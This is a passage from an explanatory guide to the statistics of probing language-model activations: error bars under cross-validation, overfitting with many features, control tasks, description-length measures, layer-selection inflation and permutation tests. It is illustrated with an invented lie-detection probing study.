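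Repeated splitting is more accurate than leave-one-out, but its naive error bars are less accurate. For leave-one-out, they are about 0.73 times as wide as they should be. For repeated splitting, they are about 0.26 times as wide, because the formula treats the 50 test sets as independent when they overlap.

Varoquaux also checked whether unstable training caused the errors. He replaced the fitted classifier with an ideal one, built from knowledge of the two clouds and so unaffected by the sample. The errors were very similar, so most of the uncertainty came from having too few test examples, and a better training method would not have removed it.

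Errors can be larger on real data than in the simulation, where all the examples were independent. In earlier experiments on brain scans, Varoquaux and colleagues set aside large validation sets and found that cross-validation was off by at least 10 points in either direction at the same 5% cut-offs. The organisers of a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans scored every entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and found discrepancies on the order of 15 points in either direction. Probing studies on language models use different data, but many have test sets no larger than these.

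### Correcting for overlapping test sets

In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio offer a simple correction for repeated random splitting. If a team makes J splits and the J scores have variance s², the naive estimate of the variance of their average is s²/J, which shrinks towards zero as the team adds splits.

If any two scores have correlation ρ, and each has variance v, the average of J scores has variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. The observed spread s² is too small a starting point, because correlated scores stay close together, and its expected value is only v(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which the team should multiply s²:

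1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The remaining problem is that nobody knows ρ. Nadeau and Bengio assume that the result on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. The correlation then comes only from the overlap between test sets, and equals the share of the data held out for testing, n_test/(n_train + n_test). Substituting this for ρ gives:

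corrected variance = s² (1/J + n_test/n_train)

For 100 splits into 80% training and 20% test data, the naive factor is 0.01 and the corrected factor is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The corrected standard error is therefore √26 (about five) times the naive one.

Suppose the invented team runs 100 such splits and gets an average accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between splits. The naive standard error is 0.65 points, which gives a 95% interval of 69% to 71%. The corrected standard error is 3.3 points, which gives an interval of 63% to 77%. With 1,000 splits, the naive standard error would fall to 0.2 points, while the corrected one would stay at about 3.3.

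The corrected figure is close to 3.2 points, the binomial standard error for 200 transcripts. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, s² has an expected value of p(1 − p)/n_test × n_train/n. Multiplying this by n_test/n_train gives p(1 − p)/n, which is the square of the binomial standard error. However many splits the team makes, the corrected figure reflects no more evidence than 200 transcripts provide.

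The assumption is false to some degree for every real probe, since a probe's errors depend on its training examples. Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge that the corrected variance can therefore be too high or too low. Varoquaux's simulation is an independent check. For 50 splits of this kind, the correction implies that naive error bars are 0.27 times as wide as they should be, and the ratio he observed was 0.26.

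Nadeau and Bengio tested their method on 20,000 images of letters, described by numerical features. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples each, trained decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and counted how often each statistical test rejected a true hypothesis. The uncorrected test on repeated splits did so far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. Using more than 15 splits did little to improve the corrected test's ability to detect real differences, so the invented team's 100 splits are more than necessary.

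Nadeau and Bengio also propose a method that doesn't require guessing ρ. The researcher divides the data into two halves, runs the resampling procedure separately on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two results. Because the halves share no examples, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half the size, which should be larger than the variance for the full dataset. It doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, because it doesn't estimate the full dataset's variance without bias. For the invented study, it would estimate the variance with 100 transcripts. A single division gives a very noisy estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio average over five to ten divisions.

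The reasoning behind the first correction doesn't work for k-fold scores. It assumes that scores are correlated only because their test sets overlap. Test folds don't overlap, so the assumed correlation would be zero and the naive formula would stay the same. But k-fold scores are still dependent through the training data.

### Counting re-splits as new evidence

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured the effect of treating reruns as independent. Their probes predict a demographic attribute, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, from a language model's activations. For each experiment, they ran five-fold cross-validation with five seeds, computed an AUROC for each seed, and tested whether the average was above 0.5. An earlier version of their analysis treated the five AUROCs as independent and divided their standard deviation by √5.

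The test's real false-positive rate was measured by replacing the activations with random noise and leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. A probe can't learn anything from noise, so every detection is false. Most configurations had 1,000 repetitions and the larger ones had 400. A test at the 5% level should have reported a signal in 5% of the repetitions. With the five seeds treated as independent, it reported one in 22% to 32% of them in the valid configurations. The rate was 37% in a configuration deliberately broken by drawing 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, which created duplicates.

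Under a one-sided test at the 5% level, a score counts as a signal when it is more than 1.645 standard deviations above chance. If the five re-splits gave identical AUROCs, averaging them would not reduce the standard deviation. Dividing it by √5 anyway would lower the real threshold to 1.645/√5 = 0.74 standard deviations, which a probe that performs at chance would exceed 23% of the time.

Without the division by √5, the test still gave too many false positives, in 7% to 11% of the valid cases. The formula for the variance of AUROC at chance, given in the previous section, assumes that the scores are independent of the labels. In cross-validation, the probe that scores one fold has learned from the labels of the others, and even on noise this made the standard deviation 1.17 to 1.31 times as large as the formula predicts. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the formula's standard deviation by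 1.4, which reduced false positives to between 2% and 4%.

In the invented study, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.041. A team that averaged five re-splits and treated them as independent would report a signal at an AUROC of 0.53. The threshold rises to 0.57 with the full standard deviation and to 0.59 with Hai and Li's multiplier, so a probe that scores 0.55 would count as a signal only under the first rule.

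The multiplier of 1.4 is specific to their pipeline. They tested it on samples of 100 to 1,000 examples, with 64 or 768 features and one type of probe. It failed in the broken configuration, where the false-positive rate was still 12%. It is safer for another team to calculate its own multiplier by running its pipeline on noise than to reuse 1.4.

Error bars in papers can also reflect how much a score varies between reruns, which can be much less than it would vary between samples. Hai and Li report an AUROC of 0.686 ± 0.004 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 300 sentences, 30% of which mentioned a demographic group. The 0.004 is the standard deviation over five seeds. For 150 independent examples of each class, the approximation in the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.03, more than seven times as large. Hai and Li note a similar limitation in another experiment, where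 they say the error bars reflect only the re-splitting of one dataset.

### Three seeds and 48 sentences

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the sample unusually well. They test whether language models represent who is meant to act in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is to leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. Their dataset has 48 hand-written items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. A linear probe predicts which of the two people is meant to act from the activations at some of the relevant words.

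Lu and colleagues score the probes by leave-one-out, so the split is always the same and the seed can change only the training. They train each probe with three seeds, for 100 passes through the data each time. With 48 items, every score is a multiple of 1/48, or about 2.1 points. The table converts the scores back into numbers of correct answers, and its last column gives the binomial standard error for 48 independent items at the average accuracy.

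| Model | Correct out of 48, by seed | Reported standard deviation over seeds | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45, 45, 43 | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40, 39, 43 | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48, 47, 47 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39, 40, 40 | 1.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30, 30, 30 | 0.0 points | 7.0 points |
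| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29, 23, 30 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31, 29, 35 | 5.2 points | 6.8 points |

The probe for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct gets 30 of 48 items right with each of the three seeds, so its accuracy is 62.5% with no spread. The binomial standard error is still 7 points, and the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 75%, which includes chance. Using the spread over seeds as the margin of error would therefore make this look like the most precise result in the table when it isn't known that precisely. The identical totals also don't show that the probes agreed, since each could have been right about a different set of 30 items.

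The probe for Gemma-4 E4B Base got 30 of 48 items right with one seed and 23, slightly below chance, with another. The reported standard deviation across three seeds is 6.4 points. This is about what guessing would produce, since a probe that guessed independently on each item would have a standard deviation of 7.2 points between runs. The reported figure is also a low estimate, because Lu and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of seeds. Dividing by two, the usual correction for small samples, gives 7.9 points.

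This instability affects one of the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues compare the probe with a second measure, which passes a model's intermediate activations through its own output layer and checks which of the two people scores higher. They report that the best probe does at least as well as this measure in all seven models. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, both score 60.4%, but the probe's score comes from a single seed. Its average over three seeds is 56.9%, which would put it below the second measure. The difference is less than two items out of 48, so the data don't support either ranking well for this model.

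Lu and colleagues' main finding is that probes recover information which the models fail to use in their answers. They use the seed table to rule out variation in probe training as an explanation. The table is suitable evidence for that because in their most extreme case the probe is right 90% of the time and the model 25%, and this gap is far larger than any spread over seeds. To find out how the results might change with different sentences, they resampled the items in 16 groups, keeping the translations of each sentence together. The resulting 95% intervals were 23 to 42 points wide.

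## What happens when features outnumber examples

With 4,096 features and 160 training transcripts, the invented team's probes could fit any labels, even random ones. Two classes can also look far apart when nothing distinguishes them. More seeds or splits don't help, because both effects come from having too few examples for the number of features.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be labelled as lies or honest replies in eight ways, and in every case a straight line can separate the lies from the honest replies. If four points form a square, with lies at two opposite corners and honest replies at the other two, no straight line can separate them. But if one corner is raised off the paper, the points become the corners of a pyramid, and a flat plane can separate them however they are labelled. Each added dimension increases by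 one the number of points that can be separated under any labelling.

The same result follows from counting equations. A probe with d weights and a constant has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring it to score every lie at exactly 1 and every honest reply at exactly −1 gives one equation per example. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so a solution exists for every set of labels. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line or two identical transcripts with different labels.

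With more examples than that, only some labellings are separable. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted them for n points in general position and a boundary that passes through the origin:

separable labellings = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Adding a constant lets the probe move its boundary away from the origin and counts as one extra feature, so d becomes d + 1. For four points on paper, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible markings. In the square, the other two markings put the lies at opposite corners.

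For 200 transcripts and 4,096 features, the sum includes every possible value of k and equals 2¹⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2²⁰⁰, the total number of ways to label 200 transcripts. The team could therefore assign the labels at random and still find a probe with 100% training accuracy.

The team would need thousands more transcripts for perfect training accuracy to be informative. According to the formula, exactly half of all labellings are separable when there are twice as many transcripts as weights, counting the constant, which here means 8,194 transcripts. The share falls sharply around that point, from 98.5% with 8,000 transcripts to about 0.05% with 8,500.

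*Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable, although real ones are not. The objection is fair when only some labellings are separable, because real labels are more orderly than random ones and so more likely to be separable. It does not affect the invented study, where every labelling is separable.

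### Classes that look further apart than they are

Hai and Li measure how far apart two classes are using the Mahalanobis separation, s, which is the distance between the class averages in units of the standard deviation within a class, adjusted for correlations between features. It is given by s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the vector of differences between the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within a class.

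To check how well they could estimate s, Hai and Li generated artificial data with 768 features, 300 examples and no true difference between the classes. The naive estimate, which substitutes the sample averages and covariance into the formula, was 3.24 instead of 0. For two bell curves, a true separation of 3.24 would mean an AUROC of 0.99.

A rough calculation explains this number. Suppose the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each class has 150 examples. Each class average then has a variance of 1/150 in each feature, and the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/150. The formula squares the differences, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Over 768 features, the squares add up to 768 × 2/150 = 10.24 on average, and the square root of that is 3.2.

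In the invented study, the same calculation gives √(4,096 × 2/100), or about 9. If the team labelled its transcripts by coin flip and plotted them along the line that joins the two class averages, the plot would show two clusters nine standard deviations apart, with nothing in between, assuming the features were independent. Even a separation this clear is little evidence that a model represents a concept unless the plot shows transcripts that were not used to choose the line.

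Cross-fitting removes this inflation by estimating the difference twice from separate data. Hai and Li split the examples into halves A and B, compute the difference between the class averages in each half, and estimate the covariance from A alone. They then use the difference from A for one Δ in the formula and the difference from B for the other, and average the result over four random splits. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so their products are positive as often as negative and average out to zero, while a true difference appears in both halves and still contributes to the result.

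On the artificial data with no difference, the cross-fitted estimate of s was 0.50 rather than zero, because cross-fitting removes the bias but not the random error. An estimate of 0.50 for s corresponds to only 0.25 for s², and an error of 0.5 or more in s² is normal with this many features and examples. Across the tests with many features per example, the typical error was 8% for the cross-fitted estimates and 75% for the naive ones.

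### Why these probes can still work

A probe can fit its training labels perfectly, including random ones, and still do well on new examples. In one of Hai and Li's experiments, only 30% of the sentences mentioned a demographic group, and the other 70% had random labels. Training AUROC stayed close to 1 at every sample size, so the probes had fitted the random labels too. With 300 sentences in total, AUROC on held-out sentences was between 0.67 and 0.73 for all 24 combinations of model and demographic attribute. According to Hai and Li's theory, no classifier could have exceeded about 0.755, because random labels are unpredictable.

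A simple probe shows how this is possible. Its weights are the differences between the class averages in the training data, and its features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If the true separation is s, the probe separates new examples by about:

s² / √(s² + 4d/n)

The term 4d/n is the sum of the squared chance differences from the previous calculation. It makes the weight vector longer without helping it separate the classes. On new examples, the weights due to chance mostly add noise, while the part that reflects the true difference still separates the classes.

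Suppose the true separation between lies and honest replies in the invented study is 3.34 standard deviations. A probe with the ideal weights would classify 95% of transcripts correctly. With 4,096 features and 160 training transcripts, 4d/n is 102, and the formula gives a separation of 1.05 and an accuracy of 70%. If the activations varied in only 50 directions, 4d/n would be 1.25 and the accuracy would be 94%. The team's 70% could therefore come from a strong signal and a poorly fitted probe, or from a weak signal and a well-fitted one.

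Real activations are usually closer to the case with 50 directions than to the one with 4,096, because their features are strongly correlated and a few directions carry most of the variance. Hai and Li estimated that their sentences' activations, which have at least 768 features, vary along only about four to seven dimensions. However, their sentences came from templates, which limits the variety, and their estimator was up to 40% too low on artificial data with 25 dimensions. The surface that the activations lie on may also be curved, in which case describing it takes more than seven straight directions.

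The width of the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, also matters. Hai and Li prove that the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most 2Λρ/√n, plus a term that depends only on n and the desired confidence. Here ρ is the radius of the data, Λ is the largest length allowed for the weight vector, and the training error includes a penalty for examples close to the boundary. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. A short weight vector can separate the classes only if the margin is wide, so the bound is tighter for a probe that separates them with a wide margin. For 200 randomly labelled transcripts with 4,096 independent features, the radius is about 64 and the margin about 4.5, which makes the first term about 2. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound places no useful limit on the error in this case.

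### Penalties, principal components and class averages

When a probe can separate its training examples, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution. Once the weights separate the examples, doubling them all raises the probability assigned to every correct label, so fitting would push the weights towards infinity. An L2 penalty prevents this by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the quantity that fitting minimises.

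The penalty also limits which weights the probe can use. Adding a component at right angles to every training example would increase the penalty without changing any training prediction, so the best weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. Training the invented team's probe therefore effectively means choosing 160 numbers and a constant instead of 4,096 weights, which is still enough to fit any labels. The penalty helps mainly by favouring directions in which the examples vary a lot. In ridge regression, a similar method that predicts the labels as plain numbers, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the weight along a principal direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the sum of squares of the data in that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with v = 100 keeps 91% of its weight and one with v = 1 keeps 9%.

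In Hai and Li's experiment with random labels, quadrupling the number of sentences reduced the gap between training and test AUROC by only 8% to 15% at the usual penalty. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it reduced the gap by 33% to 40%. The stronger penalty therefore made the training score a better guide to the test score as data grew, but the test score didn't necessarily improve, because a penalty can also shrink the gap by lowering the training score.

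Principal component analysis (PCA) is a stricter way to limit a probe. It finds the directions in which the examples vary most, without using the labels, and the team fits its probe to the first few of them. With 50 components and 160 training transcripts, Cover's formula implies that a probe could separate only a few random labellings in a million, so perfect training accuracy would be meaningful again. With all 159 available components, it could still separate every labelling. But lying may affect a direction in which activations vary little overall. With few components, PCA would drop that direction, and the probe would fail even though the model encodes lying.

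A difference-of-means probe involves the least fitting. It subtracts the average honest activation from the average lying one and uses the result as its weights, with no penalty to tune. But it estimates each weight separately, so it ignores correlations between features. If the replies vary a lot in length, the two classes will probably differ a little in average length by chance, and this can affect the weights more than a small, consistent difference caused by lying. Logistic regression with a very strong L2 penalty gives nearly the same direction when the classes are equal in size. The penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the probe assigns every example a probability of about 50%, and the fit improves fastest when the weights move along the difference between the class averages.

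### Sparse autoencoder features and scarce data

Another way to cope with too many features is to replace them with better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are non-zero for any one text. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept. If one latent meant "this reply is false", a probe could find it from a handful of examples.

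Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks ranged from detecting the phrase "living room" in a text to judging whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and probed the activations at the last token. For the tests with scarce data, they used 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples and never had fewer than 100, so differences averaged over all the datasets are fairly precise.

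Five kinds of probe on the ordinary activations served as baselines:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression without a penalty on up to 100 principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes in the training data. The regression had an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

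Kantamneni and colleagues chose among 10 possible settings for each baseline, using a method that depended on the number of training examples. With more than 128 examples, they held out 20% for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12, they left out every possible pair of examples in turn. With two or three, they had to choose by training AUROC, although almost any probe can separate three examples in a space with thousands of dimensions.

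They then imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation AUROC, and measures only that one on the test set. They compared the researcher's test results when only the five baselines were available with the results when the SAE probes were available too. Selecting by validation score avoids unfairly favouring SAE probes by trying many and picking the one with the best test score.

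Adding SAE features brought no meaningful improvement on average across the datasets at any training-set size, including when data were scarce. The procedure selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets in some conditions, so the result isn't due to SAE probes going unused. With plenty of balanced data, it selected them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and test AUROC fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that their procedure may disadvantage SAE probes, because each added method is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons with the baselines. The researchers also chose which SAEs to use partly by looking at test scores, which should have helped the SAE probes slightly. The result might not apply to better SAEs, though they consider it possible that even a model's true concepts would give probes only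 a small advantage. Selecting 16 latents from up to a million with only a few examples can also pick some that match the labels by chance, which may cancel out some of the benefit of cleaner features.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how much a positive finding can depend on the baseline. When the SAE probes could use the maximum of each latent over all tokens and the baseline could use only the last token, the SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of 60 datasets. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, the figure fell to 8.7%.

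### Control tasks for probes that memorise

Before researchers applied probes to lying, they worried that probes for grammar were learning the task themselves instead of reading grammatical information from the model. The best-known response is Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

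In Hewitt and Liang's control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech. If "dog" gets "verb", it is a verb in every sentence, in both the training and test data. Grammatical information doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was much better at memorising, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Penalties on large weights and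 smaller training sets could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes words easier to identify.

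In a control task, a word always has the same label, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes control tasks trivial and unlike language, since the best possible model memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for new words. A probe's score on a control task may therefore reveal little about how the probe handles real grammar.

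The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A model's activations usually identify the current word, which is most of what the control task requires.

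Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's original version to part-of-speech data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

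A control task is useful to the invented team only if the random labels are assigned to something that recurs across transcripts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If each of the 200 transcripts gets its own random label, no probe can predict the held-out labels, so control accuracy is about 50% and selectivity is just accuracy on the real labels minus chance. If the team wrote several transcripts from each question, it could give each question a random label. A high control score would then show that probes can identify the question and use it to predict labels when transcripts from the same question appear in both training and test folds. Even high selectivity wouldn't prove that the model represents lying, because a probe that detects the instruction to lie would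 also be highly selective.

### Measuring labels in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she doesn't use the activations, she needs 200 bits to send 200 balanced binary labels. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

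Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, and sending it takes bits too. The online code avoids sending it. Alice sends the first few labels without a probe, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses it to encode the next block of labels, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. A probe that learns from few examples makes the whole message shorter. The variational code instead counts the bits needed to send the weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise.

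Suppose the invented team sends 40 labels without a probe and the other 160 with probes that are right 70% of the time and always 70% confident. Each of the 160 labels then takes 0.88 bits on average, and the total is 181 bits, 19 fewer than without probes. If the probes are right equally often but always 99% confident, each of those labels takes 2.0 bits on average and the total is 360 bits, far more than the 200 needed without probes. Separable training data encourage this overconfidence, which increases codelength, but accuracy and AUROC do not measure it.

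Codelength distinguished real labels from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code was longer for the control task (302 kilobits against 173). Eight of ten versions of the probe were more accurate on the control task, but all ten had a shorter code for the real task. The first layer also ranked above the second by codelength with all five seeds, while the accuracy ranking changed with the seed.

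The two codes usually agreed, but they disagreed in one of Voita and Titov's comparisons between a trained ELMo and one whose upper layers had random weights. The task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

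In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the measure to follow how models learn. They trained small language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and calculated the ratio of the probes' codelengths to those for the same models before training. On tasks about grammar, the final ratios were similar across sizes. On tasks about meaning, such as recognising names, models with more than 100 million parameters had ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower, so their activations made the labels easier to encode.

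Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probes trained on about 950,000 labelled words, and even their smallest task had 6,851 training examples. The first block in their online code was 0.1% of the data. The same share of the invented study's 200 labelled transcripts would be a fifth of one transcript. The team would have to start with larger blocks, and the codelength would depend heavily on which transcripts came first.

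## Choosing the best layer or setting, and testing against chance

So far, the invented team has probed only one layer of the model. With a 32-layer model, the team would more likely train a probe on every layer and report the best score. That score will usually be above 50% even if no layer contains any information about lying.

### How choosing inflates a score

Suppose none of the 32 probes has learned anything, and the team scores each one on 40 balanced transcripts. A probe that guesses gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Let F(k) be the probability that it gets at most k right. If the 32 probes make their mistakes independently, the probability that the best one gets at least k right is 1 − F(k − 1)³². The best probe's average score is the sum of these probabilities for k from 1 to 40, which is 26.5 out of 40, or 66%.

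In 23% of such experiments, the best probe gets at least 28 of 40 examples right, which matches the 70% accuracy the hypothetical team saw in its first fold. A single useless probe does that well only 0.8% of the time.

The table gives the expected best accuracy for other numbers of useless, independent probes. The last row could represent a search over 32 layers with ten penalty strengths each.

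| Probes compared | 40 test examples | 200 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 32 | 66% | 57% | 53% |
| 320 | 73% | 60% | 55% |

The inflation is roughly the standard error times a factor that grows slowly with the number of probes, from 1.0 for four probes to 2.1 for 32 and 2.9 for 320. A small test set therefore inflates the best score more than a long list of options does. With all 200 transcripts, luck can't plausibly explain a best layer that scores 70%. A best layer that scores 58% would be weak evidence, because the best of 32 independent layers would reach that score by luck 37% of the time, compared with 1.4% for one fixed layer.

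Real layers aren't independent, because each layer of a language model adds its output to the activations it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore contain much the same numbers, and their probes misclassify many of the same transcripts. If the scores of any two layers have correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part that all layers share and a part of its own. Only the second part differs between layers, so the inflation from choosing the best layer is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is zero if all the layers make exactly the same mistakes. With ρ = 0.8, the expected best score from 32 layers on 40 transcripts falls from 66% to 57%.

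Choosing the best layer also inflates the measured accuracy of probes that do better than chance. If every layer had a true accuracy of 65%, the best of 32 independent layers would score about 80% on average when tested on 40 transcripts.

Varoquaux measured the effect of such choices on real brain scans, taken over 12 sessions while a person looked at faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other session so that the scans should no longer predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, which combined two kinds of classifier with different amounts of spatial smoothing and different numbers of selected voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan). With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the highest score was 57%, and with four it was 71%.

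A researcher with four sessions could have tried a few reasonable pipelines and reported 71% on data with nothing to find. The choice of pipeline explains only part of that score, because the average score also differed between subsets of the sessions. Varoquaux suggests that the person's attention may have drifted, or that about 100 closely related scans represented the two conditions poorly.

### Choices that use the test labels

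Selecting features before splitting the data has the same effect as picking the best test score, but it is harder to recognise as a choice made on the test set. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) warned of this problem in studies of gene activity, which often measured thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples.

Suppose the invented team's labels are random and its 4,096 features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The team keeps the 20 features whose class averages differ most across all 200 transcripts, then cross-validates a difference-of-means probe on those 20. A typical chance difference between the class averages is 0.14, but the 20 largest of the 4,096 average about 0.44. Because the team used the held-out transcripts to choose the features, the same differences appear in those transcripts, and the probe scores about 80% in cross-validation. If the team instead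 selects features separately in each fold, using only the 160 training transcripts, accuracy falls to about 50%.

Tuning can leak in a similar way. A team that cross-validates ten penalties and reports the best score has used every test label to make its choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that the resulting bias can be as large as the real differences between learning methods.

The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which makes every choice inside the training data. For each outer fold of 40 transcripts, the invented team would:

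1. divide the other 160 transcripts into five inner folds of 32;
2. cross-validate every combination of layer and penalty on the inner folds;
3. refit the best combination on all 160 transcripts;
4. score that probe once on the outer 40.

With 32 layers and ten penalties, this takes 8,005 fits, which need little compute for a linear probe. When n is small, the more serious problem is how few labels are left for each step. Each inner probe trains on only 128 transcripts. Each inner score rests on 160 predictions and has a standard error of at least 3.6 points at 70% accuracy, so the team will often fail to pick the best layer and may pick a different one in each of the five outer folds. The final score then measures the accuracy of the whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe to it, so the team can't report it as the accuracy of layer 20.

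Nested cross-validation can also give a lower score than fixing a good layer in advance. With few labels, it is often better to take the layer from earlier work, or to compare four layers instead of 32.

### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how well the whole procedure would score if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The steps are:

1. Run the full analysis on the real labels, including the choice of layer, and record the best score, T.
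2. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
3. Rerun everything that used the labels, such as feature selection, tuning and the probes for all the layers, and record the best score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least T) / (1 + B).

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the true labelling is one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. No more than 5% of such studies would therefore get a p-value of 5% or less. The 1s in the formula count the true labelling. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles do at least as well as the invented team's best layer, p = 13/1,001, or about 0.013.

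Step 3 corrects for choosing among layers because each shuffled score is also the best of 32, so it is inflated in the same way as the real one. The team has to use the same shuffled labels for all 32 layers. This preserves the correlations between layers, so there is no need to estimate ρ. A common mistake is to pick the best layer with the real labels and then shuffle the labels for that layer alone. This compares the best of 32 scores with scores from a single layer, which makes the result look more surprising than it is.

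The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests, at 32 stages of training, whether a probe can recover word categories from the vectors that a small language model uses to predict the next token. It uses 20 shuffles per category, so p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, and the paper treats the result only as a check for confounding factors. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, which divides the 5% threshold by 32, would require at least 639 shuffles.

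One shuffle can still be informative when the effect is very large. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model that reads images had received a real picture or a black one. The probes were at least 99% accurate at the best layer of every model. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on activations for 1,000 real pictures, split at random into two equal classes. Accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of the three models they checked. With one shuffle, the formula can't give a p-value below 0.5, but further shuffles of 1,000 examples would be very unlikely to produce 99% accuracy.

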